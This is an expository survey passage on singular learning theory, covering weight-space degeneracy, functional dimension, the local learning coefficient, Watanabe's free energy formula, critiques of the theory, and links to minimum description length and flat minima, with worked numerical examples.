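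Some architectures lack a continuous symmetry of this sort. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and the smooth nonlinearity tanh. For almost every setting of the weights in these networks, only finitely many other settings give the same function, and they come from reordering neurons and flipping signs. The exceptions are the "reducible" settings, whose function a network with fewer neurons could also compute. Each reducible setting belongs to a continuous family of settings with the same function.

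Rescaling can't explain why one trained ReLU network is effectively smaller than another, because it removes the same number of directions from both. The difference must come from a degeneracy that some weight settings have and others lack.

### Degeneracies that only some settings have

In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define the functional dimension as the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can alter the function, and show that it varies across weight space. In the 13-weight network it is usually ten, with three for each neuron and one for the final offset.

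Now suppose that one of the three neurons is dead. If both inputs are always between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-5)$ always outputs zero. All four of its weights can change slightly without changing the network's function, so the functional dimension falls to seven, the usual value for a network with two neurons. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero also contributes nothing to the output, but only its three incoming weights are free, because changing the outgoing weight would change the function. The functional dimension is then eight.

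Different weights can also give the same function when two neurons are identical. If the network computes $3\tanh(ux) + 4\tanh(ux)$, only the sum of the outgoing weights matters, so 5 and 2 give the same function as 3 and 4. In some networks, the two neurons' incoming weights need only be proportional. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) consider neurons that raise their input to a fixed power. If the power is 2 and the second neuron's incoming weights are twice the first's, its output is four times as large. If the first neuron's outgoing weight is 3 and the second's is 5, the first neuron can replace both with an outgoing weight of $3 + 4\times5 = 23$.

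A low-rank weight matrix is a more general version of the same thing. Take two linear layers with $2\times2$ matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the network computes $BA$. Small changes to the weights change the product by $dB\,A + B\,dA$. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible, the eight weights can alter all four entries of the product independently, which leaves four degenerate directions. If instead

$$A = B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

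no small change affects the bottom-right entry to first order, and there are five. Here the cause is easy to see, since the second hidden neuron has no connections. In a wider linear layer, one neuron's incoming weights might be the sum of two others'. None of the three would be dead and no two would be alike, but the layer could still do without one of them.

Finally, two settings of the weights may differ only on inputs that never appear in the data. Suppose $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and every example has $x_1=x_2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(5,-3)$ give the same output on every example, but on the input $(1,0)$ they give 1 and 5. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (2025) lists this as a translation symmetry, because adding any multiple of a fixed vector, here $(1,-1)$, to the weights doesn't change the outputs on the data. Even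 linear regression becomes singular on such data. In a network's first layer, this degeneracy is the same at every setting of the weights, because the data are fixed. In later layers it depends on the weights, because each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

Degeneracies of this variable kind seem to be common in deep ReLU networks even before training. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures and estimated the functional dimension of each. At depth four, 25% of the networks of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15 reached the maximum. At depth six, the figures were 1% and 5%. Besides dead neurons, the mechanisms they describe include pairs of neurons in consecutive layers that never fire on the same input, which makes the weight between them irrelevant.

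Kohn and colleagues prove that, in networks whose neurons raise their input to a high enough power, the functional dimension falls below its maximum exactly when some neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are proportional to another neuron's. Their proof requires a power above 18 even for a network with two layers of weights and no layer after the input wider than two neurons, so the theorem has little direct bearing on networks in use.

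### Degeneracy in trained networks

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues made an early attempt to connect degeneracy to the computation inside a trained network. They identified three sources of degeneracy, but did not expect the list to be complete.

1. The outputs of the neurons in a layer may be linearly dependent on the training data. If $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$ on every example, each neuron in the next layer can add $t$ to its weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$ and subtract $t$ from its weight on $h_3$. With ten neurons in the next layer, this gives ten degenerate directions.
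2. The network's output may respond to only some combinations of a layer's neurons. If it depends on the inputs to two neurons only through their sum, one input can rise while the other falls. The freedom may hold only to first order, as at the origin of $f(x)=abx$.
3. Two ReLU neurons may fire on exactly the same training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call such neurons synchronised. If the next layer uses $3n_1+4n_2$, we can replace the first neuron with one that computes $n_1+n_2$ and change the outgoing weights to 3 and 1. Each synchronised pair adds two degenerate directions to those from rescaling.

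They then show how to use this freedom to remove interactions between neurons. In the example with $h_3=h_1+h_2$, the next layer can compute the same outputs from $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone, so all ten of its connections to $h_3$ can be removed. For fully connected ReLU networks, they construct a representation in which each degree of freedom from dependent outputs or synchronised neurons corresponds to at least one non-interacting pair of variables in adjacent layers.

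This matters for the effective program because Furman's definition requires pieces that operate on only a few inputs. A densely connected network may be performing a sparser computation, which becomes visible once the redundant freedom in the weights is removed. However, the result does not guarantee that each piece ends up with few inputs. The construction is also awkward to apply when the dependence is only approximate, as it usually is in practice.

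Bushnaq and colleagues also had to adapt singular learning theory, since its standard quantities describe a minimum of the loss and real training often stops elsewhere. Away from a perfect fit, two settings can have the same average loss because they make different mistakes of the same total size. So they replace the training loss with a "behavioral loss", which compares the network with itself:

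$$L_B(w \mid w^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|f_w(x_i) - f_{w^*}(x_i)\|^2.$$

This loss always has its minimum value, zero, at the network's actual weights $w^*$, however badly trained they are. Other weights have zero loss only if they give the same outputs on every training example. Their outputs may still differ on other inputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces this risk. Of the weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ in the earlier example, it penalises $(5,-3)$ more than $(1,1)$.

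Their other change is to keep the tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, so that nearly identical functions count as the same. Suppose the loss in one weight is $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c=0.01$. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the weight can move about 0.1 either way, and the quadratic term contributes only about 1% of the loss at the edge of that range. At a tolerance of $10^{-10}$, the quadratic term dominates. They define the effective parameter count as twice the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss at the chosen tolerance. In this example, the count is about one half at the larger tolerance and one at the smaller. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem. They suggest that it should depend on the question, and that the variation between training runs might sometimes set its scale.

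### How a subroutine can fade in

Deleting a dead neuron leaves the function unchanged, so a network with 100 neurons, 60 of them dead, computes the same function as one with 40. Furman sees this as a way that a network's effective size can depend on its weights. This also answers part of the objection that a smooth path between two programs has no point where a subroutine appears.

Suppose that a network computes $g(x)$ and has some spare neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Their incoming weights are free, so we can gradually turn the spare neurons into a subroutine that computes $h(x)$ while the outputs stay exactly the same. Then we raise a single outgoing weight $q$ from zero, and the network computes

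$$g(x) + q\,h(x).$$

The behaviour changes continuously with $q$, but the functional dimension jumps when $q$ becomes nonzero. For a single spare neuron, with $h(x) = \tanh(ux)$ and $u \neq 0$, only changes to $q$ affect the function when $q=0$. Once $q$ is nonzero, changes to $u$ affect it too, so the neuron contributes two directions instead of one. In a large subroutine, hundreds of directions may become relevant at once. The jump in functional dimension therefore marks where the subroutine becomes part of the program.

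The answer is only partial, because treating a tiny $q$ as zero still requires a tolerance, and trained networks probably end up near such points rather than on them. According to *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026), idealised gradient descent from random weights has zero probability of completely disconnecting a neuron in finite time.

The existence of these smaller networks inside a larger one does not mean that training is more likely to produce them. In *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) studied which of the functions that a network with one hidden layer can compute is closest to a given target. They proved that the closest function uses all the available neurons unless a smaller network can match the target exactly. If no smaller network can, there is always some way to reactivate an inactive neuron that brings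 the network closer to the target. Any bias toward small programs in these networks must therefore come from something other than the geometry of the functions, such as the training process or the amount of weight space that each function occupies.

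## The learning coefficient as a measure of degeneracy

How much volume a function occupies in weight space depends on how much error we tolerate. The weights that compute a function exactly usually form curves or surfaces with no volume, but the surrounding region of weights that compute it approximately does have volume. The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, describes how fast that volume shrinks as we tolerate less error.

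### The volume law

Let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ be the excess loss, the amount by which the population loss of weights $w$ exceeds that of the best weights $w_0$. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. With one weight and $K = w^2$, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ allows $w$ to move 0.01 either way, and a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ allows 0.0001. With $K = w^4$, the same tolerances allow 0.1 and 0.01. The volumes are $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for the first loss and $1/4$ for the second.

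In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the excess loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl, which in suitable coordinates is $K = c_1w_1^2 + \dots + c_dw_d^2$. Substituting $w_i = \sqrt{\varepsilon/c_i}\;u_i$ turns the condition $K \le \varepsilon$ into $u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2 \le 1$, which describes a ball of radius 1. Each substitution scales the volume by $\sqrt{\varepsilon/c_i}$, so

$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\text{unit ball})}{\sqrt{c_1 \cdots c_d}}\;\varepsilon^{d/2}.$$

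So $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. If only $d'$ directions are curved and the rest are completely flat, the same calculation gives $\lambda = d'/2$. Wei and colleagues therefore treat $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters, even when it is not a whole number.

The curvatures $c_i$ affect only the constant. Doubling all of them in a ten-parameter bowl divides the volume by 32 at every tolerance, whereas adding an eleventh parameter multiplies it by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Many researchers have tried to explain good generalisation by how flat a minimum is, judged from its curvatures. Wei and colleagues point out that this argument fails in singular models, where some curvatures are zero and the formula above would divide by zero.

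The logarithm in the volume law appears when sets of best weights cross. For the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ with zero as the true function, $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which vanishes on two lines that cross at the origin. If $K = a^2b^2$ and both weights are between $-1$ and 1, the near-optimal area is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac12 \log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right),$$

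so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The near-optimal weights slowly concentrate around the crossing. The square in which both weights are between $-0.1$ and 0.1 is 1% of the total area, but it contains 42% of the near-optimal weights at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and 69% at $10^{-12}$.

### Finding λ for a general loss

Most loss functions are neither bowls nor simple products, and their near-optimal region has no simple formula. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, makes the calculation possible. It guarantees a change of coordinates $w = g(u)$, usually in several overlapping patches, after which the loss and the prior have the forms

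$$K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(w)\,dw = b(u)\,\big|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}\big|\,du,$$

with $b(u) > 0$. The whole numbers $h_j$ record how the change of coordinates stretches or squeezes volume.

A single coordinate is then easy to handle. The condition $u^{2k} \le \varepsilon$ means $|u| \le \varepsilon^{1/2k}$, and the integral of $|u|^h$ over that range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{(h+1)/2k}$. When there are several coordinates the smallest exponent dominates, so

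$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

where the minimum covers every patch and skips coordinates with $k_j = 0$. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for the minimum.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calculates the learning coefficient $\lambda$ for a small neural network with excess loss $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$. In one patch, $a = u$, $b = v$ and $c = uv(vs-1)$. The loss becomes $u^2v^4(s^2+1)$, and the change of coordinates scales volume by $|uv^2|$. The factor $s^2+1$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The candidate values for $\lambda$ are $(1+1)/2 = 1$ from $u$ and $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$ from $v$. No other patch gives a smaller value, so $\lambda = 3/4$ and the three weights count as one and a half parameters.

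There are many ways to resolve the same singularity, but Watanabe notes that all of them give the same $\lambda$ and $m$. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold.

Troiani and Murfet define $\lambda$ through the zeta function of the model,

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The integral converges when $z$ has a positive real part, and it extends to the rest of the complex plane except at poles, where it becomes infinite. The pole with the largest real part is at $z = -\lambda$, and its order is $m$. For $K = w^2$ with a uniform prior between $-1$ and $1$, the integral is $1/(2z+1)$, which has a simple pole at $-1/2$. For $K = a^2b^2$, it is $1/(2z+1)^2$, which has a double pole at $-1/2$. Both results agree with the area calculation.

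### One function, two values of λ

Now consider the network $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$, again with zero as the true function. If the output is the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, the excess loss is

$$K(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\;w_1^2w_2^4.$$

It vanishes whenever $w_1$ or $w_2$ is zero, and all of these weights compute exactly the same function.

Near the point $(w_1,w_2) = (0,1)$, the factor $w_2^4$ is close to 1, so $K$ is roughly proportional to $w_1^2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $(1,0)$, $K$ is roughly proportional to $w_2^4$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 2$ and the tolerance is $10^{-8}$, $w_1$ can move by 0.0001 around the first point and $w_2$ can move by 0.01 around the second. At $(0,1)$, one direction changes the function to first order. At $(1,0)$, both directions are degenerate, so counting first-order directions gives an absurd parameter count of zero. The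 effective number of parameters, $2\lambda$, is 1 at the first point and $1/2$ at the second.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) turns this into a general definition. Any local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss has a ball around it small enough to contain no weights with lower loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda(w^*)$, is the exponent in the volume law for the weights inside that ball. In the example, it is $1/2$ at $(0,1)$ and $1/4$ at $(1,0)$. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among the weights with the lowest loss, which is $1/4$ here.

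The LLC therefore depends on more than the function, as the size of an effective program should. Idle weights do not affect it, because a weight that can take any value extends the near-optimal region by the same amount at every tolerance and so does not change the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect it either, so the LLC is the same whether we describe a network by two weights or by their sum and difference.

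Along the line $w_1 = 0$, the LLC is $1/2$ at every point except the origin, where it drops to $1/4$. This jump occurs at a geometrically distinguished point, as the earlier test for continuous change requires.

However, the LLC doesn't determine which program a network has, because quite different mechanisms can have the same LLC. For example, in the network $f(x) = abx$, the LLC is $1/2$ at both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, although the signal stops at the first layer in one case and at the second layer in the other.

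### The free energy formula

The volume law matters for Bayesian learning because the evidence is an integral over weight space. Each set of weights contributes in proportion to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so weights with an excess loss far above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The evidence is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

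$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The last term is random but does not grow with $n$. This derivation ignores the difference between the empirical and population losses, and handling that difference makes the real proof hard.

The adjustable coin from the background section has one regular parameter, so $\lambda = 1/2$. After ten flips, $\lambda\log n$ is 1.15, and the gap between the free energy and the best total log loss was 1.08.

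Watanabe proves the formula under these conditions:

1. The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The weights lie in a closed, bounded set with a boundary that analytic functions describe, and the prior is well behaved on that set.
3. The log ratio $\log\frac{p(x \mid w_0)}{p(x \mid w)}$ is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
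4. The average square of that ratio is at most a constant times $K(w)$, a condition called relatively finite variance.

The fourth condition implies that all the best weights give the same distribution. It fails, for example, if a coin is fair but the closest a model can get is a 0.4 or 0.6 probability of heads, since both settings are equally far from the truth. Each flip changes the difference between their total log losses by 0.405, up for heads and down for tails, so after 10,000 flips the difference is typically about 40. Since $\log n$ is only 9.2, chance has far more influence than geometry on which setting is favoured. The condition always holds if the truth is realisable or the model is regular. It can fail if a singular model cannot match the truth, which is presumably the usual case for neural networks.

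Setting $\lambda$ to $d/2$, its value for a regular model, gives the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models since 1978. For a network with a million weights and a million examples, the criterion would add about 6.9 million natural units to the free energy, enough to rule out large networks in almost every case. Wei and colleagues call applying the criterion to neural networks a serious mathematical error, because its derivation requires a regular model. The true $\lambda$ of a neural network may be far below $d/2$.

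### Accuracy against degeneracy

The formula also has a local version, in which the integral covers only a small ball around a minimum $w^*$ and the free energy is approximately $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n$. We can use this to compare two solutions of one network. Suppose one has an LLC of 10 and an excess loss of 0.01, and the other has an LLC of 50 and no excess loss. Their free energies, omitting shared terms and all smaller terms, are as follows.

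| Examples ($n$) | $\lambda = 10$, excess loss 0.01 | $\lambda = 50$, no excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The less accurate solution has the lower free energy until $0.01n$ exceeds $40\log n$, at about 42,600 examples. Until then, the posterior is concentrated near the less accurate solution. At 10,000 examples, the free energies differ by 268, so the odds are $e^{268}$ to one in favor of that solution. With more data, the posterior moves to the more accurate solution, although neither solution has changed.

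The free energy formula also predicts how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Each new observation adds its own log loss to the free energy, so the expected excess loss on the next observation is about

$$\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n \approx \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Watanabe proved that the leading term of the expected generalisation error is $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, if the truth is realisable. With 10,000 examples, the expected error is about 0.001 for a model with $\lambda = 10$ and 0.005 for one with $\lambda = 50$.

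This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Wei and colleagues explain that a single best-fitting set of weights has an error of $C/n$ instead. The constants $C$ and $\lambda$ are both $d/2$ in regular models but differ in singular ones. As of 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of experimental checks of the $\lambda/n$ law only in simple reduced rank regression, which amounts to a linear network with a narrow middle layer. So $\lambda/n$ is not a forecast of the test error of an ordinary trained network.

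### Is it enough to count weights?

*My impression of singular learning theory*, a post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that we can derive the preference for simple functions without algebraic geometry. A computer can represent only finitely many weight settings, so we can count how many compute each function and call a function simple if the count is high. As with the 100-bit files discussed earlier, a function computed by one in every $2^{20}$ settings has a 20-bit description. The post models training as a random process that visits settings according to their loss, which favours functions computed by many settings. A commenter adds that the basic idea goes back to the 1990s.

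The post is right about where the preference comes from. The volume law is also a way of counting weights, and another commenter notes that the law can be stated using only calculus. Resolution of singularities is a method for calculating the law's exponent.

But a count per function gives the same complexity to every setting that computes that function. One commenter illustrates this with the network $f(x) = abx$ and a true function of zero. The settings $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both compute zero, so the count cannot explain why the posterior would favour the neighbourhood of the origin. The post's author replies that we should also count the settings that compute *almost* zero, because these are more common near the origin. This works, but it requires a tolerance, and a count of weights within a tolerance is $V(\varepsilon)$.

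Unlike a fixed count, the volume law accounts for how the preference changes with the amount of data. Suppose that two solutions differ by 40 natural units in a fixed count and that the simpler one has an excess loss of 0.01. The preference would switch to the more accurate solution after 4,000 examples. In the example above, it switches after 42,600, because more data narrow the tolerance, which shrinks the volume of the solution with the larger $\lambda$ by a larger factor.

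The post also asks why it matters which weights are likely if they all compute the same function. A commenter suggests that it matters when training stops before reaching a minimum. In the network $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$, an error of 0.1 in $w_1$ at $(0,1)$ gives the function $0.1x$, but an error of 0.1 in $w_2$ at $(1,0)$ gives $0.01x$, which is ten times closer to the true function, zero. The choice of weights also matters for effective programs because they are properties of the weights, so a number that depends only on the function cannot measure them.

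Part of the objection still holds, because a computer rounds its weights and so cannot reach the limit of ever finer tolerances. The post's author also observes that reducing the precision of weights has not made networks generalise much worse. Whatever makes networks generalise is therefore probably present at fairly coarse tolerances.

### When low λ does and does not mean simple

In a comment on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman calls the LLC basically the correct measure of complexity for Bayesian learning, because it determines the free energy and the generalisation error to leading order. But Furman warns against arguing that learning has a simplicity bias *because* it favours solutions with a low LLC. This argument is circular if "simple" just means "has a low LLC". To avoid this, we need a separate measure of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest program, and a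 reason to think that the LLC tracks it.

It need not do so. Let $h(x)$ be a table of 10,000 random numbers, and let a network with one weight compute

$$f(x) = (2w - w^2)\,h(x).$$

At $w = 0$ the network computes zero, and near that point the function changes in proportion to $w$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ if zero is the true function. At $w = 1$ the network computes the random table. If the table is the true function, the excess loss is proportional to $(1-w)^4$, because $1 - (2w - w^2) = (1-w)^2$. This gives $\lambda = 1/4$, so the random table is simpler than zero by this measure.

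Nobody would train such a network, and its single weight doesn't reflect the table that the designer built into the architecture. A reply to the post *my criticism of singular learning theory* argues more generally that the LLC measures how complex it is to represent a distribution with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the distribution's intrinsic complexity. Any link between the two must come from the parameter-function map of real architectures, not from the mathematics of the LLC.

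### Large samples, analytic functions and real data

All the formulas above hold in the limit where the network is fixed and the number of examples grows to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that neural networks may never get near this limit, because they have so many weights and the number of examples required grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of weights. The post concedes that we can't infer what happens in practice from the worst case.

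$\lambda$ also depends on exact degeneracy, which the slightest imperfection destroys. The earlier loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c = 0.01$ has a learning coefficient of $1/2$. Since $1/n$ plays the role of the tolerance, the quadratic term takes over only when $1/n$ falls to about $10^{-8}$, so the theorem, though true, describes a learner with far more than a hundred million examples. With 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner behaves almost exactly as if $\lambda$ were $1/4$.

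The post gives two cases in which the theory is expected to fail in practice. One is a linear network that learns a weight matrix as a product of two others. The theory predicts a lower $\lambda$ if some of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) are exactly zero. But in trained networks, the $i$-th singular value falls off roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, if the first value is 1, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth is 0.06, with no gap below which the values could be treated as zero. According to the post, treating the small values as zero anyway gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though it only sketches the calculation.

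The other case is modular addition, for which the post cites a calculation that treats a network's neurons as independent draws from one distribution. The post reports that experiments confirm the calculation's predictions. In this case, the free energy depends mainly on that distribution and not on any singularity. The coefficient that appears in place of $\lambda$ is irrational, so it cannot be a true learning coefficient, which is always rational.

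These objections do not undermine the idea of measuring volume at a tolerance the data can resolve. The post praises experiments that do this and objects only to presenting them as confirmation of the theory of singularities. Methods for estimating the LLC of a trained network also work at a finite scale, so their estimates may differ from the limiting exponent.

Another problem is that ReLU networks are not analytic. For example, let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w)\,x$ and let the true function be zero. Every negative $w$ gives the true function exactly, so the volume of near-optimal parameters never shrinks to zero and the exponent is 0. In Watanabe's theorem, $\lambda$ is always positive, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. *DSLT 1* predicts that the results extend to non-analytic models under suitable conditions. Analytic activation functions such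 as tanh avoid the problem.

Much real data is also only approximately independent. The words in a document depend on one another, so it is more reasonable to treat whole documents as the independent examples, which makes $n$ much smaller than the number of words.

$\lambda$ depends on the data distribution as well as on the network. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ whatever the true function is. The network $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$ has $\lambda = 1/4$ if the true function is zero, but $\lambda = 1/2$ if it is $f(x) = x$, because some small change in the weights then alters the function to first order at every optimal setting. In experiments with small networks, Wei and colleagues also found that $\lambda$ rises as the true function becomes more complex relative to the model.

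The learning coefficient also depends on the inputs. For the earlier model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, $\lambda$ is 1 if the two inputs vary separately and $1/2$ if they are equal in every example. The LLC of a fixed set of weights can therefore change when we measure it on different data. Any part of the network that is never used on the data adds nothing to the LLC.

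## Description length measured by volume in weight space

If the near-optimal weights fill one part in $2^{20}$ of a network's weight space, 20 bits are enough to specify that region. A region that fills a fraction $v$ of the space takes $-\log_2 v$ bits, just as an outcome of probability $p$ gets a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The volume law therefore gives an effective description length for a chosen tolerance on what counts as near-optimal.

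### The minimum description length principle

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which dates to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978, recommends the model with the shortest two-part code, where the first part encodes the model and the second encodes the data using the model. For a neural network, the length of the second part is the total log loss (*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, 2025). The principle does not specify how to encode the model, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes as a main problem with the simplest two-part codes.

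Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of 1,000 coin flips, about 700 of which were heads. The obvious way is to round the chance of heads to one of several evenly spaced values, transmit that value, and then transmit the flips in a code based on it. A coarser grid means the value takes fewer bits to send, but the rounding error means the flips take more. The figures in the table are averages over the possible positions of the best value between grid points.

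| Values in the grid | Bits for the value | Extra bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

For 1,000 flips, a grid of about 20 values is best. For 100,000 flips, the best grid is ten times finer, so specifying a value takes 3.3 more bits, which is half of $\log_2 100$. The description length of one regular parameter therefore grows as $\tfrac12\log n$.

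Redundancy and regret are two standard measures of a code's excess length. Redundancy is the excess over a code based on the true distribution, and regret is the excess over the best model in hindsight. The adjustable coin from the background section, with its uniform prior, has a regret of 1.08 natural units on seven heads in ten flips and 2.40 on ten heads in a row. The normalised maximum likelihood code gives each possible dataset a probability proportional to its likelihood under the best-fitting parameter. Its regret is 1.54 on every sequence of ten flips, and Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* presents it as the optimal code by worst-case regret. *Theory as data compression* (2026) prefers this code because its complexity term needs no choice of prior or parameterisation. But the term is also the same for every dataset, so it measures an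 architecture as a whole and can't be used to show that one trained network is simpler than another.

### Flat minima

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, considered rounding every weight and assigning a code length of $-\log p$ to a rounded value of probability $p$. They found the total length hard to minimise because it does not change smoothly with the weights.

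Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, instead asked how precisely each weight needs to be known. They draw a box around a trained network in weight space, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the outputs barely change. To encode a weight, the sender repeatedly halves the interval of allowed values, keeps the half that contains the weight, and writes one bit each time, until the interval fits inside the box. If a weight of 0.3 may lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, this takes four bits when the box allows an error of 0.1 and eight when it allows 0.01. The total number of bits for all the weights is the negative logarithm of the box's volume, apart from a constant.

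Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then trained networks to have both a low error and a large box. In one experiment, they compared ten such networks with ten ordinary ones on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method can misclassify fewer than 9.27% of new points. The ordinary networks exceeded this minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the large-box networks by at most 0.25. Their training method, flat minimum search, also effectively removed all but one of the 20 hidden neurons.

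The method's weakness is that it calculates the box by treating the outputs as linear in the weights. In the earlier network $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$, neither weight affects the output to first order at $(1,0)$, so the linear approximation gives an infinite box. But at the tolerance used in that example, $w_2$ can move by only 0.01.

### Why curvature is not enough

For regular models, the standard result is that a good code has a redundancy of about $\tfrac d2\log n$. Each of the $d$ weights needs a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$, as the coin did. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, start from a more exact formula for the total code length:

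$$-\log p(X \mid \hat w) + \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(w)}\,dw + \frac12\log\frac{\det J(\hat w)}{\det I(\hat w)}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the best-fitting setting, $I$ is the Fisher information matrix and $J$ is its estimate from the data. The integral measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. Sun and Nielsen point out that for a deep network the integral may be infinite, and that if the Fisher matrix is singular, its determinant is zero and has no logarithm.

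Their repair adds a small positive number to the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues and uses a prior that favours small weights. In the simplified version of their measure, a direction in which the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac12\log n + \frac12\log\left(\mu + \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the prior. If $\mu$ is positive, the cost grows as $\tfrac12\log n$. If $\mu$ is zero, the two parts cancel and leave $-\log\sigma$, which does not grow at all. This is right for a weight that can take any value, but a direction in which the loss is $w^4$ also has $\mu = 0$, and its true cost grows as $\tfrac14\log n$. With a million examples that is 5 bits, and the formula leaves them out. Sun and Nielsen also note that their prior depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

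Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the number of curved directions at any local minimum of an analytic population loss is at most $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). This number is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it equals $2\lambda$ in a regular model. Half the rank is therefore a lower bound on $\lambda$, but this bound can be zero at the points where degeneracy matters most, as it is for $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$ at $(1,0)$.

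The amount of curvature is no more reliable as a measure of size. Suppose the network $f(x) = abx$ is meant to compute $f(x) = x$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both fit perfectly. The steepest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second, so the valley of good weights is about seven times narrower at the second and takes 2.8 more bits to locate. But both settings compute the same function, and nobody would call the second a more complicated program. The 2.8-bit difference is the same at every tolerance, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at both settings.

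### Turning a volume into a message

When the multiplicity is 1, the number of bits needed to locate the near-optimal region grows as $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Lau and colleagues therefore interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Each halving takes ten extra bits at $\lambda = 10$, while at $\lambda = 1/4$ one extra bit is enough to divide the error by 16.

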